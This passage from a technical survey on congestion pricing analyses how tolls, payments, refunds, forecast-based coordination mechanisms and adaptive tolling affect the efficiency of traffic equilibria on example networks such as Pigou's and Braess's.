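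| κ | Load on road 1 | Worst ratio | Toll on road 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.333 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 to 0.75 | 1.083 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.512 to 0.545 | 1.003 | 10 |

Every route now has a high price, including road 2, where an extra driver delays nobody. At κ = 10, a driver with s = 2 who takes road 2 bears 20 units of toll on top of 1 unit of delay. If people can choose not to travel, such prices will also deter some trips that are worth more than the delay they cause.

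The designer also needs some idea of the lowest sensitivity, S_L, to decide how large κ must be. If all drivers share the same unknown sensitivity, the ratio on any network is at most 1 + 1/(κS_L), so κS_L must be at least 20 to guarantee a loss of no more than 5 per cent.

In Brown and Marden's simulations, much lower tolls were enough. They modelled three groups of travellers on a network of 13 roads, where delays rise with the fourth power of traffic. One group had a sensitivity of 100 and the other two had 0.1. The ratio was 1.31 without tolls, 1.19 at κ = 0.1 and below 1.05 once κ reached 5. They then simulated 2,314 variations with different roads, delays, demands and populations. At κ = 0.5, three quarters were within 1 per cent of the optimum. All the variations came from the same small network, so they are weak evidence about cities.

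If a law limits the size of tolls, the universal toll is not the best choice for parallel roads with affine costs. Brown and Marden show that the best local toll there is κ₁ax + κ₂b, where κ₁ is as high as the limit allows and

κ₂ = max{0, (κ₁² S_L S_U − 1)/(S_L + S_U + 2κ₁ S_L S_U)}.

When drivers' sensitivities range from 1/2 to 2, κ₂ is zero up to κ₁ = 1, so the best toll is a scaled marginal-cost toll. Above κ₁ = 1, the charge on the constant part of the delay keeps sensitive drivers from avoiding the congested road. At κ₁ = 3, κ₂ is about 0.94 and the worst ratio is 1.010. On Pigou's roads, the universal toll would need a charge of about 4.7 on road 2, five times as much, to match this ratio.

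### A network where local tolls backfire

Tolls that are safe on parallel roads can do harm on other networks. Brown and Marden place Braess's network beside a road that always takes 3, and send two units of traffic from one origin to one destination. Without tolls, traffic splits evenly between the two original routes and nobody uses the free link. Each trip takes 2, for a total of 4, which is the optimum.

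Suppose the designer charges marginal-cost tolls, and half the drivers ignore tolls while the other half have s = 1. The drivers who ignore tolls can all take the shortcut through the free link, which puts one unit of traffic on each congested stretch and makes the toll on each stretch 1. On an original route, a sensitive driver would face a delay of 2 and a toll of 1, for a total of 3, the same as on the slow road. If all the sensitive drivers use the slow road, nobody gains by switching, and the total delay is 2 + 3 = 5.

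The toll deters people who would have used only one congested stretch, rather than those who use two when one would do. The efficient pattern is also an equilibrium in this example, but a small change removes it. If the slow road takes 2.9, the only equilibrium puts all the sensitive drivers on that road and has a total delay of 4.9, compared with 4 without tolls.

Brown and Marden prove that local tolls can raise total delay even when all drivers share one origin and destination. For any local toll that affects drivers' choices, they adjust the delay on the slow road so that the toll raises total delay when some drivers ignore it. Drivers with a very small positive sensitivity to the toll can have the same effect. The universal toll avoids this problem only if sensitivity has a known lower limit above zero and the designer can set κ high enough for that limit. Foreign drivers who never receive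 the bill, or employees whose company pays it, would violate the first condition.

The same mathematics applies to drivers who voluntarily consider the delay they cause others. If half the drivers on this network counted all of that delay and the other half counted none, the total delay could again be 5, which is worse than if all the drivers were selfish.

The theorem implies that a designer who does not know the network cannot rule out harm from local tolls. It does not imply that such tolls usually do harm. On this network, a designer who knew the layout and the delay functions would see that the untolled traffic is already optimal and charge nothing.

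### Paying drivers instead of charging them

Payments to drivers are more effective than tolls of the same size if all drivers respond alike. Ferguson and colleagues prove this for any congestion game in which the toll or payment on each road can be at most β times its delay. A toll can make a road seem up to 1 + β times as slow as it is, and a payment can make it seem as little as 1 − β times as slow. The largest ratio between how slow two equally slow roads seem is therefore 1 + β with tolls and 1/(1 − β) with payments, which is larger. If β is 1/2, the ratio is 1.5 with tolls and 2 with payments.

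When sensitivities differ, payments lose this advantage as the cap rises. The table gives the worst ratio on Pigou's roads under the best toll and the best payment for affine costs.

| Cap β | Toll, all s = 1 | Payment, all s = 1 | Toll, s from 1/2 to 2 | Payment, s from 1/2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.120 | 1.083 | 1.202 | 1.188 |
| 0.5 | 1.037 | 1 | 1.120 | 1.120 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.037 | 1.120 |
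| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.010 | 1.120 |

Here the two are equal when the cap is 1/2. Ferguson and colleagues show that, for parallel affine roads that all carry traffic when there are no tolls, the two are always equal at β = 1/S_U if the designer chooses the unit of money so that S_L S_U = 1.

Beyond a certain point, a larger budget for payments doesn't help. On Pigou's roads, the best payment for drivers with sensitivities s from 1/2 to 2 is 0.4 on road 2. A payment of 1/2 would be optimal if all drivers had s = 1. But if they all had s = 2, they would value that payment at one unit of delay and all take road 2. The social cost would then be 1, the same as with no payment.

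A large toll makes up most of a driver's cost on every route, so greater sensitivity to money raises the costs of all routes together and has little effect on which one the driver prefers. A payment offsets part of the delay, and the small difference that remains can change a lot with sensitivity. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if a toll and a payment under their respective caps give the same guarantee for identical drivers, the toll's guarantee is at least as good when drivers differ. Large enough tolls can overcome any differences in sensitivity, but no local payment can.

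In the example with two origins, the marginal-cost toll leaves the social cost 4 per cent above the optimum, while a payment that works perfectly for identical drivers leaves it about a third above. A designer with a small budget and fairly uniform users, such as one company's commuters, may still do better with payments.

### Average sensitivity or the road network

A designer who can't find out everything may have to choose between surveying drivers and studying roads. Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2019), in *Utilizing Information Optimally to Influence Distributed Network Routing*, compare the value of these two options for two parallel roads with affine costs and sensitivities from 1 to 10. They allow for the possibility that one road is unused when there are no tolls, and they choose the best scaled marginal-cost toll in each case.

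| What the designer knows besides the range | Worst ratio |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.176 |
| The average sensitivity | 1.139 |
| The road network | 1.09 |
| Both | 1.049 |

Knowing the average removes about a fifth of the worst-case excess, and knowing the network removes about half. Knowing the network helps more because the designer can tell when a toll is more likely to do harm than good. If even the scaled toll would leave all the least sensitive drivers on road 1, a lower toll cannot move them and a higher one would push too many sensitive drivers away, so the best scale factor is zero. Setting it to zero avoids the mistake in the example where road 2 takes 2.25.

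The average sensitivity gives little information about how many drivers will leave a road at a given price, because very different populations can have the same average. On Pigou's roads, the right fixed toll depends on the median instead. But the ranking changes when the average is close to either end of the range. An average of exactly 1 or 10 would mean that all drivers have that sensitivity, and the designer could then reach the optimum without knowing the network.

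These figures cover only two roads and one family of tolls. What form the best toll takes when the designer knows the network but not the sensitivities is still an open question, so knowing the network could help more than the table shows. Information about the network is also often easier to get. Traffic counters can measure how delay varies with load, while sensitivities can be inferred only from the choices people make when they face a price.

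## Deciding whether payments count as a cost

Most results about tolls leave payments out of the social cost because the money, unlike time spent in a queue, goes to someone who can spend it or hand it back. Cole and colleagues point out that this accounting makes sense only if the toll operator can return the revenue to the players, directly or indirectly.

On Pigou's roads, the marginal-cost toll reduces the total delay from 1 to 3/4. Drivers on road 1 have a delay of 1/2 and pay 1/2, and drivers on road 2 have a delay of 1 and pay nothing. Each driver's delay plus toll is therefore 1, the same as before the toll. The operator collects the whole saving of 1/4 as toll revenue, so drivers gain only if the operator returns it to them.

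### Refunds that keep the incentive

Suppose the operator divides the revenue equally among all drivers. Each receives 1/4, leaving a net cost of 3/4. The refund is the same on either road, and no single driver is large enough to change it, so the even split of traffic remains the equilibrium.

A refund that depends on the route can change the equilibrium. If the operator returns the money to the drivers on road 1, each gets back what they paid, so the toll has no effect. Everyone takes road 1, and the social cost returns to 1. If the money goes only to drivers on road 2, the refund adds to the toll's effect. The load on road 1 drops to about 0.38, and the social cost is 0.764 instead of 0.75. The designer could correct this by charging drivers 1/4 on road 1 and paying them 1/4 on road 2, which leaves every driver with the same net cost of 3/4 as the equal refund.

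Even an equal refund can weaken the toll when players are large. In the atomic version with four drivers, the optimum puts two on each road, and each driver on road 1 pays 1. A driver who moves from road 2 to road 1 raises the revenue from 2 to 6 and receives a quarter of it. The move would raise this driver's cost from 4 to 5 without the refund, but with the refund the cost stays at 3.5. Three drivers on road 1 therefore becomes an equilibrium too, with a social cost of 13 instead of 12. Fixing the refund at 0.5 per driver in advance avoids the problem.

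### Who gains and who loses

The result for Pigou's drivers depends on how many of them there are.

| Demand | Cost per driver, no toll | Delay plus toll | After an equal refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

At a demand of 0.5, the toll changes nobody's route, but it makes each driver's delay plus toll twice the delay alone. At 0.75, it reduces total delay, but drivers are worse off until they get most of the money back. If collecting the toll uses up more than a quarter of the revenue, they lose overall even if they get the rest back.

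An equal refund can also move money between groups. Suppose the same authority runs Pigou's roads, which serve one unit of drivers, and a separate road with delay x that is the only option for another half unit of drivers.

| Cost per driver | No toll | Toll, no refund | Equal refund to everyone | Each group gets its own money back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers with two roads | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
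| Drivers with one road | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

Total delay is the same in the last three columns. Drivers with only one road pay a toll that cannot change their behaviour, and the equal refund passes a third of what they pay to the other drivers. A separate refund for each group avoids this transfer and keeps the toll's incentive, because drivers cannot change groups by choosing another road.

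When people can stay at home, refunding only the travellers cancels the toll. In the earlier example of a single road with a toll of 1/3, the operator could instead give everyone 1/9, including those who do not travel. Keen travellers would still be worse off by 1/18, because they pay 1/3 but receive only 1/9 and save 1/6 in delay. In all, 39 per cent of people lose, although the population as a whole gains. The result also depends on how people value time, since a driver who would pay a lot to save a few minutes can gain even before any refund.

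### When the money cannot come back

Cole and colleagues study the case where payments count in full, so the designer minimises delay plus tolls. They prove that with affine delays and a single origin and destination, marginal-cost tolls never lower this total. On a road with delay ax + b, a driver bears 2ax + b in delay and toll, which is the delay the road would have with twice the load. Each driver's delay plus toll across the network therefore equals the delay they would face without tolls if there were twice as much traffic. More traffic never reduces the delay drivers face in such a network, so the tolls cannot lower the total. In the first table, for example, drivers bear 1 with the toll at a demand of 0.5, the same as without it at a demand of 1.

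The proof also works if every road has a delay of the form axᵖ + b with the same power p. When p = 4, the toll has the same effect as multiplying the traffic by about 1.5. Cole and colleagues found a network with step-like delays where marginal-cost tolls do lower the total cost, including tolls, but they consider it contrived. They left open whether this can happen with convex delays.

Other tolls can help, such as the one on Braess's free link, which nobody ends up paying. Closing the link would have the same effect. Cole and colleagues prove that when costs are affine and all traffic has the same origin and destination, no tolls reduce the total more than removing the right roads does.

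To prove this, they take the smallest network that could be an exception and, among its best tolls, the set with the lowest sum. Every road in this network carries traffic, and the cost of a trip changes linearly when one toll changes slightly. Lowering a toll must raise the cost, or the sum would not have been the lowest. Because the change is linear, raising the toll would then lower the cost, which contradicts the assumption that the tolls were the best.

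With other cost functions, tolls can do much better than closures. Suppose two units of traffic cross Braess's network. Each side road takes 1 up to a load of 1/2, and 2 soon after that. The stretches before and after the link are free up to a load of 3/2 and take 1 at a load of 2. Without tolls, everyone takes the link and bears 2. If the authority closes the link, each side road carries one unit and takes 2, so everyone still bears 2. A toll of 1 on the link leaves one unit of traffic there and moves half a unit to each side road. The stretches before and after the link are then free, so every driver bears 1, either as the toll or as time on a side road.

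In larger networks of this kind, with n junctions, tolls outperform the best closures by a factor of n/2, rounded down. This is also the largest factor by which tolls can reduce drivers' costs in any network of that size. With affine costs the limit is 4/3, because tolls can at best produce the optimal traffic without collecting any money.

The best tolls are also hard to find. Cole and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee delay plus tolls within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the minimum, even with affine costs. Charging no tolls already guarantees 4/3. Their proof builds a version of Braess's network around another network of free roads. If that network contains two separate routes between the right pairs of junctions, tolls can reduce the cost of a trip to 3/2. If it does not, every trip costs at least 2 whatever the tolls. Deciding which case holds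 is NP-hard. Tolls that minimise delay alone, however, are easy to compute for convex costs. A designer who cannot refund the money should therefore look for particular roads that do harm, as the free link does, rather than charge on every road by formula.

### How much the payments can add

Karakostas and Kolliopoulos (2004), in *The Efficiency of Optimal Taxes*, show that for large classes of cost functions, the burden of tolls that produce the optimal traffic is bounded relative to the lowest possible total delay. For affine costs, total delay plus tolls is at most twice that minimum. With marginal-cost tolls, this holds because a load of x on a road with delay ax + b contributes 2ax² + bx in delay and tolls, which is at most twice its delay of ax² + bx. The ratio is exactly 2 on a single road with delay x.

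For atomic players and linear costs, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos show that delay plus taxes need not be much larger than the lowest possible delay, even in games whose equilibria are very inefficient without taxes. Under the fixed global toll av from Paccagnan and Gairing's method, where v is the planned load, the delay is at most twice the optimum. The inequality behind that guarantee also limits the payments to twice the optimum, so the two together are at most four times the optimum. Without tolls, players never bear more than 5/2 times the optimum, so this guarantee does not justify charging the toll if the money is lost. In the six-resource game for two players, the bad equilibrium is still an equilibrium under this toll, so the players pay 6 on top of their total delay of 10.

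### Adding delay instead of charging

Sometimes the designer can only slow players down, for example with a signal that holds cars at the entrance to a road. Nobody can refund that time, so it has to count as a cost. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* studies a designer who may raise any road's delay before the demand is known. It compares the equilibrium cost, including the added delay, with the lowest cost on the original roads.

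On Pigou's roads, the designer could leave road 1's delay unchanged up to a load of 1/2 and double it above that. Half the drivers then use road 1 with a delay of 1/2. Anyone who joined them would face a delay of 1 or more, so the others stay on road 2. The social cost is 3/4, and nobody experiences the added delay. The jump is essential because if the delay rose continuously, drivers would keep joining until road 1 was as slow as road 2, and everyone would face a delay of 1.

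For parallel roads with affine costs, such jumps lower the worst ratio to below 4/3 at every level of demand, and to 1.19 when there are two roads. *An Improved Tax Scheme for Selfish Routing* (2016) obtains comparable results by adding step functions to the delays.

A forecast of demand lets the designer aim for the optimum itself. In *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks*, Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025) show that each road in use must then keep its original delay at its forecast load. Just above that load, its delay must be at least as high as on the slowest road in use. Their mechanism makes the smallest changes that meet these conditions. With affine costs, it is optimal if the forecast is right, and its total cost is at most twice the optimum if the forecast is wrong. No mechanism that is optimal for a correct forecast can guarantee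 less than twice the optimum for a wrong one.

A small forecast error can produce almost that factor. Suppose road 1 has delay x, road 2 has delay 1 + 1000x, and the forecast demand is 0.501. The optimum puts a tiny amount of traffic on road 2, where the delay is 1.001, so the delay on road 1 must jump to 1.001 when its load passes the forecast. If demand turns out to be 0.51, nearly everyone is on road 1 above the threshold. Their total delay is about 0.51, while the optimum is 0.26, which drivers would have almost exactly reached with no intervention.

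### Forecasts in general congestion games

*Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to all congestion games with polynomial costs. For nonatomic players and affine costs, the designer chooses a number β between 1 and 2 that expresses confidence in the forecast. The designer then computes the equilibrium for the forecast traffic as if each road had delay βax + b. Each road keeps its delay of ax + b up to its load in that equilibrium, and above that load the delay becomes βax + b. With β = 2, this is the jump on Pigou's road 1.

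If the forecast is right, some equilibrium has a cost of at most 4/((4 − β)β) times the optimal cost. No matter how wrong the forecast is, the equilibria that minimize the potential function have a cost of at most 2β times the optimal cost. A separate bound covers every equilibrium.

| β | Forecast right | Forecast wrong, lowest potential | Forecast wrong, every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 2 | 1.333 |
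| 1.25 | 1.164 | 2.5 | 1.641 |
| 1.5 | 1.067 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

For affine costs, the last column is never higher than the one before it, so its limit is more useful. With steeper costs, the last column can be higher. For quadratic costs and full confidence in the forecast, the limits are 27 for every equilibrium and 9 for those with the lowest potential. A value of 1.5 seems sensible for affine costs because it removes four fifths of the worst-case excess when the forecast is right and leaves much less at risk when it is wrong.

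The results in the first column guarantee only one good equilibrium. Requiring every equilibrium to be optimal can make costs much higher, as an atomic example shows. Player 1 can use resource A or B, and player 2 can use either B alone or A and C together. A and B each cost x per player when x players use them, and C costs 0.001. The total cost is lowest, at 2, when player 1 uses A and player 2 uses B. If they swap, so that player 1 uses B and player 2 uses A and C, the total is 2.001, but this is also an equilibrium because neither gains by moving. To break it without harming the good equilibrium, the designer must raise the cost of C to about 1. If the first two players are then absent and a third player needs C, that player bears about a thousand times the original cost.

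Tolls that are optimal for a forecast can also stop being optimal when the forecast is slightly wrong. Christodoulou and colleagues prove this with two groups of players and four resources. Resources 1 and 4 always cost 1, while resources 2 and 3 each cost x, where x is the load on that resource. Players in group 1 use resource 2 and either resource 1 or resource 3. Players in group 2 use resource 3 and either resource 4 or resource 2. The forecast is half a unit of players in each group.

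In the optimum, everyone adds the resource with the constant cost, and each player has a total cost of 3/2. Without intervention, everyone adds the other one and has a total cost of 2. To keep group 2 off resource 2, the designer must make it cost at least 1 as soon as its load exceeds 1/2, and the same applies to resource 3. If both groups are very slightly larger than forecast, group 1 alone pushes resource 2 over the threshold, and group 2 does the same to resource 3. Every player then has a total cost of at least 2, and the ratio returns to 4/3, its value without the mechanism.

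A marginal-cost toll would handle the same error easily. At the forecast demand, each player has a delay of 3/2 and pays 1/2, so each also bears a total of 2. But the toll rises smoothly with the load, so the delay stays close to 3/2 when the groups are slightly larger. The operator can also return the payments.

Christodoulou and colleagues prove a weaker version of the result, with a ratio of 7/6, for games where all players have the same options and for road networks with several origins and destinations. The result does not apply to networks with one origin and one destination, because there the designer can leave room for extra traffic on the slowest route in the forecast optimum, so that a slightly higher demand does not trigger the added delay. The cost then changes with demand without a sudden jump, but it can still rise steeply. In the example with delays x and 1 + 1000x, the extra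 drivers would go to road 2 and face a delay of about 10 each. The total would be 31 per cent above the optimum, which is lower than the earlier figure of nearly twice the optimum but still higher than if the roads were left alone.

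## Setting and adjusting tolls when costs are unknown or change over time

A fixed toll set for the wrong demand can do more harm than no toll. A designer without a trustworthy forecast or cost function can instead adjust the toll in rounds. In each round, the designer observes the load on a road, estimates the externality xℓ′(x) at that load, moves the toll towards the estimate and waits for drivers to respond. The corrections can overshoot because each new toll changes the load on which the next one depends.

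### Three rounds on Pigou's roads

Suppose the toll τ on road 1 stays the same throughout a round. Drivers then settle where x + τ = 1, so the load is 1 − τ. After each round the designer sets

new toll = (1 − a) · old toll + a · xℓ′(x),

where the step size a lies between 0 and 1. The delay on road 1 has a slope of 1, so the externality equals the observed load. The table starts with no toll and everyone on road 1.

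| Round | Toll and load, a = 1/4 | Toll and load, a = 3/4 | Toll and load, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.438 and 0.563 | 0.563 and 0.438 | 1 and 0 |

The right toll is 1/2. With a step size of a = 1/4, the toll rises towards it. With a = 3/4, the first toll is too high, but the error halves every round. After three rounds, the social cost is about 0.754 for both step sizes. With a = 1, everyone takes road 1 in one round and road 2 in the next, so the social cost is 1 every round, the same as without a toll.

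Each round multiplies the error in the toll by 1 − 2a, so a step of a = 1/2 would reach the right toll in one round. If road 1 has the steeper delay x⁴, the factor is 1 − 5a, and the toll settles only if a is below 2/5. A step of 1/2 would then set the first toll at 2, which empties the road. Steeper delays require smaller steps, so a designer who doesn't know the delay curve should start with small ones.

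Comparing two rounds also gives the slope of delay with respect to load. Tolls of 0 and 0.25 produce loads of 1 and 0.75 and delays of 1 and 0.75, so the slope is 0.25/0.25 = 1. If delay is nonlinear in load, this is only the average slope between the two loads. Loads that are closer together give a more local estimate, but one that is more sensitive to errors in measuring delay.

### Drivers who adjust gradually

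In these rounds, drivers settle completely before the toll changes, but real drivers change their habits gradually, and some change for the worse. Sandholm, in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, keeps the toll on every road equal to xℓ′(x) at the current load while drivers are still adjusting. The planner knows each road's cost function but not how many people want to travel or how much they value their trips.

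Sandholm allows drivers to adjust their routes by any process that meets four conditions. The flow of switches must vary continuously with the state of traffic, and switching must not change the total number of drivers in a group. Routes that gain drivers must, on average, have lower delay plus toll. This condition applies to the sum over all groups, so some individual groups may violate it. Finally, the process may stop only at an equilibrium.

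The toll makes the potential equal to the social cost, so the social cost falls as drivers move to routes with lower delay plus toll. Sandholm proves that if total delay on each road is convex, traffic reaches the optimum from any starting point. A process in which drivers only copy successful drivers violates the last condition, because nobody ever tries an empty route, but the result still holds if every route has some traffic at the start.

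Once traffic has settled, the designer can freeze the tolls. Drivers will then return to the optimum after any disturbance to their behaviour, but the frozen tolls will be wrong if demand changes.

*Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) extends the result to people with private preferences among routes, departure times and staying at home. The planner doesn't need to know these preferences, because people already take them into account when they choose. The paper also covers drivers who adjust once a day instead of continuously. If the adjustments are small enough, traffic ends up as close to the optimum as the designer likes. This condition concerns how fast drivers respond, unlike the step size a, which the designer controls.

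With finitely many players, the toll can leave bad equilibria in place, and players who gradually improve their choices may end up in one. Sandholm (2005), in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, studies players who choose partly at random but usually pick the better option. Their occasional mistakes let them leave a bad equilibrium, and if mistakes are rare, they spend nearly all their time at the optimum in the long run. Reaching the optimum can take a long time, though, because players rarely make the mistakes needed to leave a bad equilibrium.

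### Traffic that never quite settles

Drivers constantly enter and leave real roads. *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) models parallel roads where a random amount of traffic arrives in each period and a random share, μ on average, leaves. New arrivals choose road i with a probability proportional to exp(−βcᵢ), where cᵢ is its current delay plus toll. When β is high, they nearly always choose the road with the lowest cᵢ. The authority updates each toll with the formula used in the three rounds above, which requires only that road's load and cost function.

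The step size a must be much smaller than μ, so that traffic has almost settled before the tolls move noticeably. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance of the loads and tolls from their targets is eventually of order

μ + a/μ.

Slower tolls shrink the second term but leave the first, which comes from the random turnover of traffic.

The target is slightly off the optimum, because drivers who choose with some randomness spread out too much. If Pigou's road 2 took 0.8 instead of 1, the best load on road 1 would be 0.4. With β = 10, the loads and tolls balance when the load on road 1 is about 0.417. The gap disappears as β grows.

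Simulations support updating tolls continuously. *Distributed Dynamic Pricing of Multiscale Transportation Networks* (2019) compares load-dependent marginal-cost tolls with constant tolls set correctly for the optimum. Both reach the same long-run performance, but the load-dependent tolls reach it faster and are much more robust to changes in the network or the traffic.

### Learning the cost functions too

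All these results assume that the designer knows how delay rises with load. Cui, Fazel and Du (2024), in *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, drop this assumption. Their designer posts a toll, lets the players reach equilibrium, and sees only the load and delay on each resource. They still assume that delays and marginal-cost tolls do not fall as load rises, and that the slope of the delay changes no faster than a known limit, B.

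The designer estimates the unknown toll between observed loads by linear interpolation. A small extra charge that rises with the load makes the equilibrium unique and keeps it from jumping when a toll changes slightly. Exploration is hard because the designer can't directly put traffic on a road to observe the result. Cui and colleagues instead use tolls that bring players to the point of switching. A further small change then moves some of them and gives the designer new information about at least one resource.

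With F resources, the algorithm comes within ε of the lowest social cost in a number of rounds proportional to

F²B/ε.

Testing every toll on a fine grid would take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with F. The formula also does not depend on the number of possible routes, which can be enormous. Even so, with 20 roads, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, it gives 40,000 rounds before any constant factor, or more than a century at one round a day. This is an upper limit for a designer who knows almost nothing about the network, and most road authorities have some idea of their delay curves. In a computer network that settles in seconds, 40,000 rounds would be feasible.

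### Drivers who learn from their own trips

Drivers, like the designer, may not know the delays. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, Fudenberg and He (November 2026) studied travellers who see only the delays on roads they have used. Trying an unfamiliar route may take longer today but help with later trips, so a traveller's willingness to explore depends on patience. Fudenberg and He prove that traffic approaches equilibrium as travellers become patient and long-lived, with or without fixed tolls. The travellers' initial beliefs must satisfy a technical condition that limits, among other things, how strongly beliefs about different roads can depend on each other.

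For affine delays and fixed tolls equal to the externality at the optimum, the loss from incomplete learning has a simple limit. Let x be the actual load on a road with delay ax + b and x* the optimal load, so that the toll is ax*. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

social cost − optimum = Σ (ax + b + ax*)(x − x*), summed over the roads.

The right side is what drivers would save in delay and tolls, at current prices, if they took the routes of the optimal plan. At the same prices, they would save at least as much if each took the cheapest route. So if drivers lose an average of 1 minute by not being on their cheapest route, the average delay is at most 1 minute above the optimum. Fudenberg and He also show that errors in the fixed tolls raise the social cost by at most twice the largest error on any route. This limit can be very loose. On Pigou's roads, a toll of 0.4 instead of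 0.5 adds 0.01 to the social cost, while the limit is 0.2.

Impatience can cancel the benefit of a toll. In an example with two routes, a trip on route A has a delay of 1 with probability x, where x is the share of travellers using it, and no delay otherwise. Route B always has a delay of 1/2. New travellers believe that A is delayed three quarters of the time. If they weight the next trip less than a third as much as the present one, nobody ever tries A, although it is empty and would have no delay. A toll of 1/4 on A raises this threshold to a half. With the toll, patient travellers approach the optimum, where a quarter of them use A and the average delay is 7/16. Impatient travellers all stay on B and have a delay of 1/2, which is also the average for patient travellers without a toll. In such a case, publishing current travel times may help more than adjusting the toll.

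### When delay costs some groups more than others

Sandholm's result allows for differences in what people gain from a trip, but it assumes that they all place the same money value on a minute of delay. If they value delay differently, a toll equal to the current money value of the externality still makes the best plan an equilibrium, but Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, shows that traffic may settle somewhere else.

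The example has two identical roads with delay x and one unit of traffic. Half the drivers lose 1/2 per unit of delay, and the other half lose 3/2.

| | Even mix | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed drivers on roads 1 and 2 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 0 |
| Hurried drivers on roads 1 and 2 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/12 and 5/12 |
| Delay on roads 1 and 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 7/12 and 5/12 |
| Toll at the current externality | 1/2 and 1/2 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
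| Money cost of all delay | 0.5 | 0.479 |

The best plan reserves the quieter road for hurried drivers. But if both roads start with the same mix of drivers, they have the same delay and the same toll, so nobody has a reason to move. This even mix is a saddle point of the social cost, which rises if both groups shift towards the same road and falls if they separate. Some other starting points also lead to the even mix.

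A small disturbance can eventually separate the groups, so few starting points lead permanently to the even mix. But the separation is slow. In the imitation process that Fujishima studies, an overload on one road dies out about 18 times as fast as a separation of the groups grows. Traffic could stay close to the even mix for a long time, and the designer would see balanced roads and stable tolls.

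The remedy uses less information about current traffic. The designer computes a best plan in advance from the size of each group and its cost of delay, then observes only the total load on each road. The designer sets each toll as if the road had the planned mix of drivers. In the example, six sevenths of the drivers on road 1 are relaxed under the plan, so the average cost of delay there is 9/14 and the toll is 9x/14. Everyone on road 2 is hurried, so its toll is 3x/2. At equal loads, the tolls are about 0.32 and 0.75, so drivers start moving to road 1. With these tolls, the best plan is the only equilibrium.

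Fujishima proves that imitation leads to this plan for two groups and two separate roads with linear delays. Swapping the roads gives an equally good plan, and tolls based on the current mix don't favour either one. The remedy works by selecting one of the two plans, so it needs different rules for two identical roads, which no local scheme can provide.

### How much a wrong cost estimate matters

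A designer may have to set tolls from estimated costs without being able to correct them later. Chiu and Ferguson (2025), in *Robustness of Incentive Mechanisms Against System Misspecification in Congestion Games*, study atomic players under local tolls computed from the wrong cost functions. They prove that in any given game, sufficiently small errors create no new equilibria. In every allocation that isn't an equilibrium, some player gains by switching, and because there are finitely many allocations, the smallest of these gains is positive. A small enough error in the tolls can't cancel it, so the worst equilibrium is no less efficient than it would be under the correct tolls.

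How small the error must be depends on the game. For a guarantee that covers every game in a class, any error can matter, and Chiu and Ferguson use a linear program to bound the damage. With two players and affine costs, the program is small enough to solve by hand. The toll with the lowest price of anarchy charges 2a/3 to a lone user of a road with delay ax + b, and a/3 to each of two users. If the estimate of a on each road may be wrong by a fraction δ in either direction, the price of anarchy is

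(5 + 2δ)/3.

| Largest error in the slope | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.667 |
| 10% | 1.733 |
| 25% | 1.833 |
| 50% | 2 |
| No toll | 2 |

The guarantee worsens at a steady rate as the errors grow, and with errors of 50 per cent it is no better than without a toll. The worst case can occur with just one driver. On a road whose delay is x when x drivers use it, a lone driver should pay a toll of 2/3, but pays 1 if the designer overestimates the slope by half. Delay and toll then add up to 2, so the driver is equally willing to take an untolled road with a constant delay of 2, which is twice the optimal delay of 1.

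With this toll, overestimating slopes does more harm than underestimating them. If the designer may underestimate slopes by up to half but never overestimates them, the price of anarchy is 1.833. A designer with a range of plausible slopes should therefore choose an estimate towards the lower end.

### Congestion that builds up during the day

In the games so far, each road has a single load. During rush hour, the delay also depends on when a driver sets out, and early drivers can delay later ones but not the reverse. Sandholm models this with two departure times. Suppose the delay equals the load, and half of the early load is still on the road when the late drivers arrive. If 0.6 units of traffic leave early and 0.4 leave late, the early delay is 0.6 and the late delay is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. An early driver should pay 0.6 for delaying other early drivers and 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 for delaying late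 ones, a total of 0.8. A late driver should pay 0.4, for delaying other late drivers.

Because some traffic delays other traffic without being delayed by it in return, the game without tolls has no potential function, and drivers' route choices might never settle as they gradually adjust. The tolls create a potential function, so traffic moves towards the optimum.

William Vickrey's 1969 bottleneck model treats time as continuous. Drivers pass a point with limited capacity, a queue forms when too many arrive at once, and each driver weighs time in the queue against reaching work too early or too late.

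Suppose 6,000 commuters want to be at work at 9:00, and a bridge on the way lets 3,000 cars through per hour, so the rush must last two hours. A minute of being early is half as bad as a minute in the queue, and a minute of being late is twice as bad as a minute in the queue. For simplicity, the trip takes no time apart from the queue.

The first and last drivers face no queue, so in equilibrium the first driver's cost of arriving early must equal the last driver's cost of arriving late. The first therefore arrives 96 minutes early, at 7:24, and the last arrives 24 minutes late, at 9:24. Each bears a cost equal to that of 48 minutes in the queue, and so must every driver in between.

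| Arrival | Cost of being early or late | Queue without a toll | Toll that removes the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:24 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 8:12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 9:00 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 9:12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
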